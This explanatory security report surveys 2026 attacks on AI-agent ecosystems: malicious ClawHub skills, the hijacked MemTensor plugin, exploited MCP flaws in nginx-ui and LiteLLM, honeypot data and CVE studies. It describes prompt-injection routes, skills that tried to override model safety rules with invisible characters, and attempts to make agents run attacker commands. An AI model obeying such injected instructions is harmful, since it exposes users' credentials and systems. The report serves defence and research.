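OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that people connect to their email, calendars and messaging accounts. Its users get skills from a registry called ClawHub. At the start of February 2026, Koi (2026) checked all 2,857 skills there and found 341 malicious ones. Of these, 335 appeared to come from one campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc.

These skills posed as cryptocurrency tools, YouTube utilities and, under misspelled names, ClawHub's own program. The "Prerequisites" section of their instructions listed something else to install first. On Windows this was a ZIP file whose password kept antivirus software from scanning its contents. On a Mac it was a command to paste into the terminal, which installed Atomic Stealer, a password stealer that criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. The malware was not in the skill's folder, so a scan of the skill's files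 would not have found it.

OpenClaw's creator responded by adding a way for users to report skills, according to Secure Blink. By 16 February Koi had counted 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700. The number had more than doubled, but the share had fallen from 12% to about 8%.

The security company Snyk examined 3,984 skills that had been on ClawHub by 3 February. *Technical Report* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026) lists 1,467 skills with a security issue, 534 with a critical one, and 76 that the team confirmed by hand as malicious. The headline of the company's blog post (Snyk, 2026) refers to "1467 Malicious Payloads", although many of those skills only did something risky, such as reading public web pages or handling payments. The headline also gives the share of skills with prompt injection as 36%, compared with 2.6% in the technical report.

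| Who counted | Skills examined | What the total includes | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 | Matched a suspicious pattern | 4,287 | 4.4% |
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 | Did something suspicious when run | 762 | 0.8% |
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 | Confirmed by two reviewers after running | 157 | 0.16% |
| Koi, early February | 2,857 | Judged malicious | 341 | 12% |
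| Koi, 16 February | More than 10,700 | Judged malicious | 824 | About 8% |
| Snyk | 3,984 | Had a security issue | 1,467 | 37% |
| Snyk | 3,984 | Had a critical issue | 534 | 13% |
| Snyk | 3,984 | Confirmed malicious by hand | 76 | 1.9% |

### Why the totals differ

Searching for patterns is quick but produces many false alarms. Liu and colleagues ran a scanner from the network equipment company Cisco on their collection, and at most 1.1% of the skills it flagged as critical were among those they had confirmed as malicious. It flagged a standard Python function for searching text as an attempt to inject code, and made-up keys in test files as leaked keys.

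Confirming each case by hand removes most of these errors but takes much longer. Snyk's team did not have time to review everything its scanner flagged, so its count of 76 malicious skills is a minimum. The count also depends on what counts as malicious. Two of the 76 took "no malicious action per se", in the team's words, but inserted invisible characters into the agent's messages and tried to override the model's safety rules.

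Copies affect the counts even more. Snyk counts a skill once however many versions it has, but counts it again if someone republishes it under another name. Counting each campaign once would reduce Koi's 341 skills to four cases by Koi's own grouping. Four may be too many, because three skills that Koi lists as a separate campaign fetched their Mac malware from the same internet address as ClawHavoc. The same method would reduce Liu and colleagues' 157 to at most 73.

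Adding the totals would count some skills twice. Snyk found eight malicious skills still available on ClawHub when it published its report, and four of them have names that also appear on Koi's list.

Part of the difference is probably real, because attackers uploaded skills to ClawHub in bulk, while the registries in Liu and colleagues' study gathered whatever skills were on GitHub. Snyk checked the 100 most used skills on another registry, skills.sh, and found no critical issues. Popular skills may therefore be safer, although Snyk warns that publishers can inflate download counts.

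The share of skills on that registry confirmed as malicious is the most useful figure for somebody choosing a skill. The number of campaigns better indicates how many attackers are involved. None of these totals shows how many people installed a malicious skill or lost anything. Liu and colleagues write that "real-world incidents" have confirmed exploitation at scale, but one of their two examples is a ransomware demonstration by Cato Networks. The other is an espionage campaign, which they describe in their reference list as attackers using Claude Code with malicious MCP servers, not as an attack through skills.

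### The MemTensor compromise

A plugin adds code to the agent's own software. In September 2026 attackers took over a genuine OpenClaw plugin made by MemTensor, the developer of MemOS, an open-source memory system for agents. The plugin looks up relevant memories before the agent answers a prompt and saves new ones afterwards. The attackers also took over MemTensor's Python library, MemoryOS.

The Hacker News' *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI* (2026) cites SafeDep's explanation of how they gained the right to publish. Like many projects, MemTensor used an automated process on GitHub to build and release its packages. This process had access to tokens for npm and PyPI, and anyone with those tokens could publish under MemTensor's name. The attack went like this:

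1. The attackers added changes to MemTensor's code through a maintainer's GitHub account.
2. The changes made the release process hand over the publishing tokens.
3. The attackers used the tokens to publish new versions containing a program called sckit, which steals credentials.
4. In the OpenClaw plugin, sckit started with the agent and again at every memory lookup. In the Python library, it started when an application loaded the library.

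The program looked for credentials for npm, PyPI, GitHub, Amazon's cloud and many other services, and sent them to the attackers' server. At each memory lookup, the plugin also passed it the text of the user's prompt. Blocking installation scripts would not have stopped the malware.

The malicious versions of the plugin (0.1.21, 0.1.23 and 0.1.25) and the library (2.0.34) appeared between 02:23 and 05:55 UTC on 23 September, according to 林 (2026) in *首波AI代理記憶體供應鏈攻擊現蹤 npm與PyPI平台遭蠕蟲入侵*. Plugin versions 0.1.22 and 0.1.24 were clean, perhaps because the attackers were testing changes to their malware. PyPI soon quarantined the library, but the malicious plugin versions were still on npm when The Hacker News published its article that day.

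The credential stealer sckit contains code for publishing itself in other packages with stolen tokens. 林 calls the attack a worm but reports that nobody had seen it spread beyond MemTensor.

### Impostors and hijacked packages

In March 2026, *GhostClaw Unmasked* (Palas, 2026), written for JFrog, described a malicious package called `@openclaw-ai/openclawai` that posed as an OpenClaw installer. It tricked users into giving it their system password, stole their data and gave the attackers remote control of the machine. Users could have avoided it by following the installation link on OpenClaw's own site. But the same precaution would have led MemTensor users to the malware, because in that case the name and publisher were genuine.

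The useful defences against impostors come before the first installation. Users can start from the real maker's site and refuse to install "prerequisites" from strangers. Registries can look for names that imitate popular ones. Snyk recommends that registries also hold back any skill with a critical finding until a person has reviewed it.

Pinning a version works well against a hijacked package but doesn't help against impostors. Users who had pinned the plugin at 0.1.20 and the library at 2.0.33 were safe as long as they did not update. Waiting a day before installing new releases would also have helped, because Socket published *MemTensor npm and PyPI Packages Compromised in Credential-Stealing Supply Chain Attack* (Zanki, 2026) less than seven hours after the first malicious version appeared. Waiting is less reliable against impostors, because some of the skills in Liu and colleagues'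 study may have gone undetected for three months.

Pinning also fails if a skill fetches new instructions while in use. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of Moltbook, a website for AI agents, whose skill told agents to check every few hours for a new version and download it. Anyone who controlled the website could have changed the instructions for all its users, about 1.5 million by Snyk's figure. Snyk's team advises developers to put everything in the skill itself and leave updates to the registry.

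Maintainers have to protect the release process. *Hardening GitHub Actions Against Insider Threats* (Zanki, 2026) covers trusted publishing, release approvals and revocation. With trusted publishing, the registry accepts releases from a named build process that gets a new short-lived credential each time, so there is no permanent token to steal. This would have blocked the theft of MemTensor's tokens, but an attacker who can change the build process may still be able to publish through it. In May 2026, a worm called Mini Shai-Hulud published malicious releases of about 170 packages this way. OpenSourceMalware reports that the releases carried valid provenance attestations, which are signed records of where and how a package was built. These records can expose an impostor, but they don't show that the code is safe. Requiring a second person to approve each release would be a stronger defence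 when attackers control only one maintainer's account.

Restricting network access can limit the damage from both kinds of package. A firewall that let the MemTensor plugin contact only its memory service would have stopped sckit from reaching the attackers' server. After an infection, users have to replace every credential the package could have read.

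## Which flaws attackers have used

Victims of the MemTensor compromise and the fake MCP servers installed the malware themselves, so the attackers did not need to exploit a flaw. In other cases, attackers have exploited flaws in genuine MCP software. The best-documented cases involve two web applications that added MCP features: the web server manager nginx-ui and the AI gateway LiteLLM.

### How the two exploitation lists differ

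CISA lists an exploited flaw only if users have a remedy, so its list leaves some exploited flaws out. runZero's *KEVology* gives the example of BlackLotus, a Windows flaw that was missing from the list because CISA could not realistically tell federal agencies to stop using Windows.

VulnCheck has a lower threshold. According to its *Coverage Criteria*, the company adds to its list any flaw that somebody has publicly reported as exploited or that its own sensors have detected, whether or not a patch exists. If the flaw has no CVE number, VulnCheck contacts the vendor responsible or assigns one itself. In May 2025, VulnCheck said its list was 173% larger than CISA's and that it added flaws 27 days sooner on average.

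A CISA entry is therefore somewhat stronger evidence. US federal agencies must also fix the listed flaw by a deadline. A VulnCheck entry may rest on a single public report, in which case it adds no independent evidence to that report.

### The unprotected endpoint in nginx-ui

Many websites use the program nginx to receive visitors' requests. Administrators can manage it through nginx-ui, a web interface that recently gained an MCP server so that an AI assistant can change the configuration too. The server used an older form of the HTTP transport with two addresses, or endpoints. The client opens a connection at `/mcp`, receives a session ID, and sends its tool calls with that ID to `/mcp_message`.

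Pluto Security, which discovered the flaw, published the code that set up the two endpoints. Simplified, it looked like this:

```go
r.Any("/mcp",         IPWhiteList(), AuthRequired(), handler)
r.Any("/mcp_message", IPWhiteList(), handler)
```

The second line lacks `AuthRequired()`, the login check. The remaining check compares the sender's address with a list of permitted addresses, but the list is empty by default and nginx-ui treated an empty list as permission for everyone. The endpoint gave access to 12 tools, seven of which could change or restart the web server. An attacker could use them to send all of a site's traffic through their own machine and collect visitors' passwords.

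This flaw is CVE-2026-33032, with a severity score of 9.8. Pluto Security reported it on 4 March 2026, and the maintainers released version 2.3.4, which added the missing check, on 15 March. Pluto Security says the fix came one day after its report, but the dates in its own timeline are 11 days apart. The CVE record followed on 28 March.

Recorded Future's *March 2026 CVE Landscape* (2026) lists the flaw among 31 that attackers exploited that month. According to Rapid7 (2026), VulnCheck added it to its list on 13 April, the same day Recorded Future published its report. The matching dates and VulnCheck's criteria suggest that VulnCheck may have relied on Recorded Future, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Nginx-ui MCP Flaw Actively Exploited in the Wild* treats the two as independent. Neither company has published what the attackers did or whom they attacked. The Cyber Security Agency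 of Singapore's alert, *Critical Vulnerability in Nginx UI* (2026), first states that attackers are exploiting the flaw but later says they are "reportedly" doing so.

Pluto Security found 2,689 copies of nginx-ui on the public internet by searching for its icon, but could not determine from this search which copies had the fix. It is also unclear which version first included the fix. The official CVE record lists versions up to 2.3.5 as vulnerable, while Pluto Security checked the source code and considers 2.3.4 safe. Rapid7 advises upgrading straight to 2.3.6.

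### Whether the nginx-ui attack needed a second flaw

The attack uses two requests. The first goes to `/mcp`, which checks for a login, and includes `node_secret`, the password for the MCP feature. Only the second, which carries the session ID from the first, goes through without a login. Pluto Security nonetheless advertises the attack as needing no credentials. SC Media's *Nginx-ui MCP missing authentication flaw actively exploited* describes the flaw more carefully, as one that helps attackers who have a session ID.

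The Hacker News (2026) describes how an outsider could get the password. Versions before 2.3.3 had another flaw, CVE-2026-27944, also scored 9.8, that let anyone download a full backup and the keys to decrypt it. The backup contains `node_secret`. On those versions, an attacker could combine the two flaws to take over the web server without knowing anything in advance. Version 2.3.3 had only the MCP flaw, so an attacker would have needed to get the password or a session ID some other way.

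According to the published account, an outsider needed a second flaw or a leaked secret, so the score of 9.8 looks too high for the MCP flaw alone. The backup also contains users' credentials and the site's private encryption keys, so an attacker who had it might have been able to log in normally, with little need for the MCP endpoint. Nobody has published enough about the real attacks to show which route the attackers took.

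### LiteLLM's test endpoints

LiteLLM is a gateway that passes requests from a company's applications to models from many providers. It stores the company's key for each provider and issues its own keys to employees. It can also connect to MCP servers, and administrators can test a new server before saving its entry.

Two endpoints carried out this test. According to OSV's *LiteLLM* (2026), they accepted a complete server configuration, including the command, and ran that command on the gateway's machine. They checked that the sender had a valid LiteLLM key but not that the sender was an administrator. A developer whose key was meant only for asking a model questions could therefore run programs on the machine that held everyone's provider keys. OX Security had found the same mistake in many other products.

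The flaw, CVE-2026-42271, has a score of 8.7 and affects versions from 1.74.2 until 1.83.7, which fixed it by restricting both endpoints to administrators. When the flaw became public on 20 April 2026, an attacker still needed a key to exploit it.

A flaw in Starlette, the web framework LiteLLM uses to handle requests, removed this obstacle. According to Tenable's *CVE-2026-48710*, Starlette built a request's address from its Host header without checking that the header was well formed, until version 1.0.1 added that check. Horizon3.ai's *CVE-2026-42271 Chained with CVE-2026-48710* reports that on 1 June the security company's researchers used the Starlette flaw to get past LiteLLM's login check and then ran commands through the test endpoints. They rated the severity of the combination 10.0, while the Starlette flaw alone is rated 6.5.

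Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* reports that the security company Wiz scanned 3,074 public LiteLLM gateways in February 2026. Of these, 294 accepted the default master key published in LiteLLM's documentation, and 191 of the 294 required no login.

### What attackers did with LiteLLM

CISA added CVE-2026-42271 to its list on 8 June. At the time, The Hacker News reported that nobody had said who was attacking, how, or whether the attackers also used the Starlette flaw. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* says that federal agencies had until 22 June to fix the flaw.

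More detail came from honeypots, or decoy machines. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes an attack on a LiteLLM decoy:

1. The attacker asks LiteLLM to test a made-up MCP server whose start-up command is a short Python program.
2. LiteLLM runs the program, which downloads a cryptocurrency miner and starts it in the background.
3. The program deletes the downloaded files, but the miner keeps running in memory.
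4. The program then answers LiteLLM as a real MCP server would, so the test appears to succeed.

The attackers also got the output of their commands back through MCP, in the description of a fake tool. Whoever wrote this knew the protocol at least well enough to imitate a server.

Microsoft (2026) investigated a break-in at a real LiteLLM gateway and published its findings on 26 August. The attackers copied passwords and provider keys from the gateway's memory, then used the database password to read LiteLLM's tables of models and employee keys. They installed a miner, removed rival miners and added a login key of their own so they could return. Microsoft is highly confident that they came in through the exposed gateway. It is less certain which flaw they used, and describes the intrusion only as "consistent with" the LiteLLM and Starlette flaws.

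The evidence for a link to the ransomware group Qilin is even weaker. Wiz attributes the claim to unnamed "external researchers", and Indusface repeats it in a timeline without giving a source.

eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that CISA added seven more flaws on 2 September, including three in AI or workflow software. The alert, reproduced in Viry.cz's *CVE-2026-59822*, lists the Starlette flaw, which means attackers have used it somewhere, but the entry does not show that they used it against LiteLLM. The alert also lists CVE-2026-49869 in the workflow program Kestra, a flaw that Microsoft had discussed a week earlier and that is unrelated to MCP.

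The third, CVE-2026-59822, is in the login check for LiteLLM's MCP gateway. When the check failed to validate a user's OAuth token, it let the request through with no restrictions, so a one-character token was enough. Corgea lists versions before 1.84.0 as affected. Wiz, which discovered the flaw, reports that attackers exploited it on its decoys. But the only request Wiz prints is for a list of models and does not call an MCP tool, so its public evidence here shows much less than its evidence for the miner.

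LiteLLM was a frequent target in 2026, and none of the attacks described here involved MCP. In March a group called TeamPCP published malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, and Brandefense reports another malicious release, 1.107.0, in October. In both cases, updating to the newest version put users at risk. Attackers also exploited a database flaw, CVE-2026-42208, which CISA listed in May, according to Paganini's *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in BerriAI LiteLLM* (2026). Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* describes attempts to exploit another flaw, CVE-2026-40217, in a feature for custom code.

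### MCP Inspector's uncertain status

Evidence conflicts on whether attackers have used the flaw in MCP Inspector, whose proxy once ran commands from anyone. The exploit tracker EIP marks the flaw as exploited in the wild, citing VulnCheck, which listed it on 15 October 2025. The same page gives CISA's assessment of exploitation as "none".

EIP's summary of how the exploit works describes an attack on MCPJam Inspector, the separate tool with a similar flaw. Of the five "public exploits" that EIP collected, two target MCPJam's tool, one is a training exercise about leaked login tokens, one only checks whether a server is vulnerable, and one exploits the flaw in question. An AI model wrote these descriptions, and the tracker filed all five under the numbers their publishers had chosen, whether or not those were correct.

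This confusion doesn't discredit VulnCheck's entry, which is about three months older than the public record of the MCPJam flaw. Somebody may well have attacked an exposed copy of MCP Inspector, since the attack was easy and the details had been public for months. But the only known evidence is the date on VulnCheck's list, which doesn't describe the attack.

### How demonstrations became attacks

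mcp-remote, the adapter that could run a command hidden in a malicious server's login address, is a clearer case. In November 2026 MITRE's record still had CISA's note from July 2025 that no exploitation was known. The record's page also shows an EPSS score of 0.77. EPSS is a statistical forecast of the chance that attackers will try a flaw in the next 30 days, so it is not a report of attacks. MCP Inspector, which VulnCheck does list as exploited, has an EPSS score of about 0.02 on EIP's page.

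Later accounts exaggerated the flaw. Docker's *MCP Horror Stories*, which promoted Docker's own way of running MCP servers, is headed "The Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 437,000 Environments". That figure is mcp-remote's total number of downloads, and users were at risk only after connecting to a malicious server. It was not a supply chain attack, because nobody had tampered with the package. Docker also promises cases in which attackers succeeded against "actual organizations and developers", but names no victim. It uses JFrog's phrase "in a real-world scenario" to help argue that a real attack took place, although JFrog was describing a test.

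*MCP Security 2026* (2026) cites "437,000 compromised downloads" in its opening line and calls the flaw the first fully documented case of its kind "in the wild". It also says "attackers" escaped the official filesystem server's folder and exploited Cursor's stored approvals, but security researchers had done both on their own machines. It describes a real attack incorrectly too, saying the `postmark-mcp` package stole API keys when it actually copied emails.

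The same error appeared in coverage of LiteLLM within weeks. Tech Jacks Solutions writes that Horizon3.ai confirmed active exploitation of the combined flaws, but Horizon3.ai had reported only its own test. The error did less harm here because attackers were using one of the two flaws. A claim of exploitation is worth checking for a victim or decoy, a date, and somebody who saw the attack. The mcp-remote stories lack all three.

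### The evidence for each flaw

The table runs roughly from the strongest evidence of use by attackers to the weakest.

| Software | Best public evidence | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Mittwald's MCP server | The operator confirmed a break-in affecting 56 customer projects | Whether the flaw was in its own code |
| LiteLLM test endpoints (CVE-2026-42271) | CISA's list, an attack on a decoy, and a real break-in that fits | Whether this flaw caused the break-in |
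| LiteLLM MCP login (CVE-2026-59822) | CISA's list and requests to decoys | What attackers gained |
| Starlette (CVE-2026-48710) | CISA's list | Which software they attacked through it |
| nginx-ui (CVE-2026-33032) | Recorded Future's report and VulnCheck's list | Everything about the attacks, including whether the two sources are independent |
| MCP Inspector (CVE-2025-49596) | VulnCheck's list, as cited by EIP | Whether VulnCheck's source saw an attack on this tool |
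| MCPJam Inspector (CVE-2026-23744) | Public exploit code | Whether anyone has used it |
| mcp-remote (CVE-2025-6514) | JFrog's demonstration | Whether attacks went unnoticed |
| Official filesystem and git servers, Cursor, Claude Code | Researchers' demonstrations | The same |

OX Security's attack on the LangFlow settings page was a demonstration. Recorded Future lists a different LangFlow flaw, CVE-2026-33017, as exploited in March 2026. Pluto Security's attack on `mcp-atlassian`, a community server for Atlassian's products, was also a demonstration. It combined two flaws to run code from another machine on the same local network.

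Attackers have mostly exploited flaws in programs that run all day on public servers. The flaws in Cursor, Claude Code and mcp-remote affect a developer's own machine. Honeypots would miss an attack there because they imitate servers, and the developer might never find out. The difference the table shows between servers and desktop tools is probably real but likely smaller than it looks.

### What decoy servers recorded

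In late 2025 GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, set up three kinds of decoy MCP server. One had no login, one required an API key, and one imitated a developer's server with an exposed key. Scanners found all of them within days, but nobody tried an attack specific to MCP. mbgsec's *What GreyNoise Learned from Deploying MCP Honeypots* (2025) praises the design but notes that it left out a server whose code is on GitHub, where an attacker might look first.

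Cohen and Fogel (2026), of Pillar Security, recorded 35,000 attack sessions on decoy AI systems over 40 days starting in December 2025. Techzine reported that by the end of January, 60% of the attack traffic came from a campaign searching for MCP servers. CISA would not count such searches as exploitation.

In July 2026, Santander Pelaez reviewed 14 days of logs from a small, ordinary web host that ran no AI software (*Someone Is Scanning for Your MCP Servers and AI Assistant Credentials*). Machines at 49 addresses had sent it a correctly formed MCP greeting and waited for a reply. Others had requested files such as `.cursor/mcp.json`, which can contain API keys and which developers sometimes upload to a website by accident. The AI-related searches totaled about 200 requests, far fewer than the searches for well-known weaknesses in ordinary web software.

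OffSeq's *AI-Native security platform* summarises an experiment that ran a decoy MCP server with no login from May to July 2026. About 1,000 sources reached the server, 596 communicated with it over MCP, and 24 misused its tools. Those 24 ran 628 shell commands, read files 255 times and searched the secret store 248 times. Tool calls rose from 39 in May to 877 by mid-July, though with so few attackers, one or two could account for much of the rise. Somebody later tried three of the stolen credentials on a live Amazon cloud account, in two cases to run AI models at the owner's expense.

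Those 24 attackers used a tool for running commands that the server offered to anyone who connected. Such an attack exploits no flaw, so neither CISA nor VulnCheck can list it, even though an open server may be the easiest target.

### Agents or exposed servers

Most of these attackers seem to have been looking for any exposed server. The miners in the LiteLLM attacks use only the machine's processor, and the intruders in Microsoft's case tried to remove other people's miners, as they would on any hijacked computer. The scanners in Santander Pelaez's logs requested AI credentials in the same run as Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud credentials.

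Attackers have also learned what makes an AI server valuable. On Wiz's decoys, they read LiteLLM's master key from the running program because it was not stored in any file. They also asked the model to name itself to judge what the key was worth. In another of Microsoft's cases, the attackers altered the document search program RAGFlow to capture each new provider key as a customer entered it. These keys can be resold or used to run expensive models for free. One attacker on a LangFlow decoy hid a miner in a folder called `.claude`, where an administrator would expect Claude Code's settings.

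There is much less evidence of attackers trying to control an agent. Wiz reports that attackers targeted LangChain, Flowise and other software, trying to make an agent run a command that would contact their server. If it did, they knew the agent could run commands, and in successful cases they installed a miner. Wiz reconstructed the prompts from the programs that ran afterwards, so some of these attempts may have been ordinary code injection. The Composio break-in, where the attacker took over an internal AI agent, is a clearer example.

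An MCP endpoint on the public internet needs a login on every address that accepts tool calls, and the machine behind it should hold as few keys as possible. The nginx-ui maintainers added a test of about ten lines that sends a request without a login to both MCP endpoints and fails if either accepts it. This test would have caught the flaw before release.

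## What the vulnerability databases show

Attackers have used only a few of the MCP flaws on public record. Two research teams tried to count the recorded flaws by searching for "MCP" in entries up to February 2026. He et al. counted 24, and Shi et al. counted 53.

### How 119 records became 24

He and colleagues cut their 119 records to 108, then to 36, 28 and finally 24. Deciding whether a flaw belongs to an MCP component is harder than spotting a record that uses "MCP" for something unrelated, and the team admits that it takes judgement. For example, if a chat program that supports MCP has a flaw in its login page, someone studying the protocol might leave the flaw out, but the program's owner would want to know about it.

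Reviewers agreed on 96.7% of the exclusions in the sample they checked. This suggests they applied the rules consistently, but they could still have been wrong where they agreed.

He and colleagues also report that they kept every high-severity case known from public advisories. Their list of the 24 flaws contradicts this, because it lacks the MCP Inspector flaw, which Lumelsky called one of the first critical flaws in Anthropic's MCP software, and the mcp-remote flaw, which has a score of 9.6. Both programs have "MCP" in their names, so the search should have found them, and the paper cites both flaws. The list also lacks the two flaws in the official filesystem server. It includes CVE-2025-68205 as type "other", with none of the three causes the team looked for, so a reader can't tell why it is there.

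Of the 24 flaws, 11 are in servers, eight in clients and five in libraries. One of the client flaws, CVE-2026-23523, is in Dive, a desktop application that manages a user's MCP servers. Before version 0.13.0, a malicious link could add an attacker's server to Dive, or replace an existing one, without properly asking the user. Another, CVE-2026-22785, is in Orval, which generates MCP code from a written description of a web service. An attacker could hide code in the description's summary text, and the code ran when a developer used Orval on the description.

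### How 116 records became 53

Shi and colleagues found 116 records in the NVD, and two of the researchers picked out 35 that concerned open-source MCP servers. Limiting the set to servers excludes clients such as Dive.

The team then looked for flaws without a CVE number. It had already collected 100 MCP server projects from GitHub, starting with the most popular, and it searched their security advisories and issue pages for words such as "vulnerability". The 25 advisories it found only repeated the NVD records, but the 147 issues contained 18 more flaws, which brought the total to 53 flaws in 45 servers.

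A third of the total therefore came from reports that a search of the NVD would miss. The share of all MCP flaws that lack a CVE number may be different, because the team searched for CVE records on any open-source server but read the issue pages of only 100 popular projects.

Shi and colleagues found 35 server flaws, while He and colleagues found 11 in nearly the same search results. He and colleagues also counted flaws in clients and libraries, so they should have found more CVE records overall. They must have selected records more strictly or overlooked some. For example, they left out the Markdownify flaw, which is in an MCP server and has a CVE number.

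### Which mistakes are most common

| Kind of flaw | He and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Command injection | 7 | 27 |
| Path traversal | 5 | 9 |
| Remote code execution | 4 | 0 |
| Code injection | 0 | 2 |
| SQL injection | 0 | 2 |
| Server-side request forgery | 0 | 3 |
| Unauthorised access | 2 | 6 |
| DNS rebinding | 2 | 4 |
| Other | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 24 | 53 |

Of the 24 flaws in He and colleagues' study, 16 are command injection, path traversal or remote code execution. Shi and colleagues group flaws differently and classify 43 of the 53 in their study as "taint-style", meaning that untrusted input reaches a sensitive operation, such as running a command or opening a file, without an adequate check.

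The categories don't match exactly, partly because remote code execution is a result, not a cause. He et al. classify the MCPJam Inspector flaw as remote code execution and blame poor input validation. But the tool accepted commands from anybody, which is a failure of access control. They also list it as a server, although it is a tool for testing servers.

Command injection accounts for half of the flaws in Shi and colleagues' study, yet only 5% of the 1,856 tools they examined are meant to run terminal commands. The comparison is rough because the tools and the flaws come from partly different servers, but it suggests that many of the command injection flaws are in tools that have another purpose but call a command-line program in their code.

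The server `ios-simulator-mcp`, which lets an assistant operate a simulated iPhone, has a flaw of this kind, CVE-2025-52573. According to *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026), the server passed the model's arguments to a shell without cleaning them. The general mistake and its usual repair look like this, with an invented program name:

```js
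exec("simulator tap " + position)
execFile("simulator", ["tap", position])
```

The first line passes the shell a single piece of text. If `position` contains a character that ends one command and starts another, the shell runs both. An attacker could use prompt injection to make the model send such a value. The second line starts the program directly and passes `position` as one argument, so no shell interprets it. He and colleagues recommend this approach, but it would not have protected the git server, because git itself read the attacker's value as an option.

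A server for the design program Figma also had a command injection flaw, CVE-2025-53967. *MCP Security Through the Lens of CVE Data and Breach Analysis*, a post by a company that sells MCP monitoring, cites Figma and mcp-remote as examples from "real-world breach reports". The post doesn't name a victim in either case, and the public evidence on mcp-remote is a demonstration.

One example of path traversal is CVE-2026-27825 in `mcp-atlassian`, the community server that Pluto Security attacked in its demonstration. According to Dumbris in *Q1 2026 MCP CVE Roundup*, the flaw let an attacker write files to any location and has a score of 9.1. An attacker who can choose a file's location and contents can often run code by replacing a file that the machine later executes. Beber did much the same on a Mac through the official filesystem server. Dumbris adds that the default permissions of `mcp-atlassian`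 helped turn file writing into code execution.

He and colleagues blame the concentration of such flaws on "the absence of security requirements in the MCP protocol specification", but their own table attributes 18 of the 24 flaws to poor input validation and only three to a gap in the protocol. Requiring developers to check file paths wouldn't ensure that they do it correctly. The filesystem server's developers did check paths, but they made a mistake in the check.

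These tables also can't show what share of the total danger comes from coding mistakes, because data theft by prompt injection, as in the GitHub and Supabase demonstrations, seldom gets a CVE number.

### How long repairs took

Maintainers had fixed 41 of the 53 flaws in Shi and colleagues' study. They had replied about nine others without fixing them, and had not replied about the remaining three. The fixes came an average of 37.3 days after disclosure. The unfixed flaws had been public for an average of 92.3 days when the team stopped collecting data, so their total exposure will be longer.

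Shi and colleagues measured repair time from the first public report to the commit that fixed the code, which leaves out any time a maintainer spent on a private report. Cyata privately reported the git server's unchecked paths in June 2025, and Anthropic committed a fix on 17 December, the same day the CVE records came out, so by this method the repair took zero days. The method also leaves out the wait between the commit and a release. Anthropic corrected the source code of its PostgreSQL server but never published the corrected version on npm.

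The average fix changed 203.6 lines of code in 3.3 files, and the team concludes that repairs are not usually one-line patches. The average is weak evidence for this, because a single 5,000-line commit among the 41 fixes would raise it by more than 120 lines, and developers often put tests and unrelated changes in the same commit as a fix. A median would have been more useful. The serious flaw in nginx-ui was one missing login check.

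Four of the 41 fixes left the flaw exploitable. Maintainers most often rewrote the dangerous operation more safely (19 cases) or filtered its input (17 cases). In three cases they removed the feature, and in two they isolated it. Filters are easy to get wrong, as the loopholes in Markdownify's filter showed. A recorded fix is good evidence that a maintainer responded, but someone still has to test it.

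Shi and colleagues have a reason to emphasise the burden of code repairs, because they propose an alternative called SpellSmith. It adds security warnings to a server's tool descriptions and has the model reconsider each call. They tested it with 792 malicious prompts on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. About 64% of the prompts succeeded at least once without a defence, compared with only one prompt when SpellSmith was used.

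Having the model reconsider seems to provide most of the benefit, since that alone cut the figure to about 3%. Even a warning about the wrong kind of flaw cut it to about 13%, so the model may respond to any hint of danger. The experiments did not measure how often SpellSmith refuses legitimate requests. SpellSmith can't protect a server from an attacker who calls the server directly, without a model, as was possible with nginx-ui. It may be useful until the code is repaired, but it doesn't remove the flaw.

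### Whether the git server flaws are critical

He and colleagues report that 87.5% of their flaws, or 21 of 24, are critical or high in severity. They describe all three of the git server's 2025 flaws as critical, which the official scores mostly contradict:

| Flaw | GitHub's score (CVSS 4.0) | NVD's score (CVSS 3.1) |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-68143, any folder as a new repository | 6.5, medium | 8.8, high |
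| CVE-2025-68144, an option in place of a version name | 6.3, medium | 7.1, high |
| CVE-2025-68145, a repository other than the configured one | 6.4, medium | 9.1, critical |

As the numbering authority, GitHub scored the flaws. The NVD's own scores appear in Intruder's *CVE-2025-68143*, Secualive's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025) and, for the last flaw, GCVE (2025).

The only critical score, for CVE-2025-68145, depends on the NVD's doubtful assumption that the attack involves no user. The NVD assumed some user involvement for the first two flaws, and in Cyata's scenario all three require somebody to be using an agent that reads the attacker's text. With that assumption changed for CVE-2025-68145, the scoring formula gives 8.1, which is high but not critical.

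The paper's own references list scores of 8.1 and 7.1 for two of the flaws, which don't support the critical label either. The references also seem to swap the two flaws. The paper advises users to install version 2025.12.17 of the git server, but the same references list 2025.12.18 as the fixed version.

The broader claim about severity depends less on which scores are used. Using GitHub's scores for the git server would lower the share of flaws rated critical or high from 87.5% to 75% (18 of 24), while using the NVD's scores would leave it unchanged.

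Checking severity this way will become harder because NIST now adds its own scores to only some flaws. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that records published before 1 March 2026 that NIST had not yet processed are now "Not Scheduled", unless CISA lists the flaw as exploited. Both studies' periods fall entirely before that date. The Hacker News reports that users can email NIST to request an assessment.

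### Whether the number of flaws is rising

He and colleagues write that disclosures are accelerating, but their dates can't show this. Fourteen of the 24 flaws have January 2025 as a placeholder date, and the data gives only a year for 20. More exact dates were available. The NVD page for CVE-2025-68144, for example, gives a publication date of 17 December 2025. He and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that their dates allow only a coarse view.

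The year in each CVE number gives a rough date for each flaw. Seventeen of the 24 numbers are from 2025 and seven are from 2026, although the search covered only the first two months of that year. The apparent sharp rise is exaggerated because the missing Inspector, mcp-remote and filesystem flaws all have 2025 numbers. CVE submissions overall are also increasing, and The Hacker News reports that they were nearly a third higher in the first three months of 2026 than a year earlier.

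### Headlines about the number of CVEs

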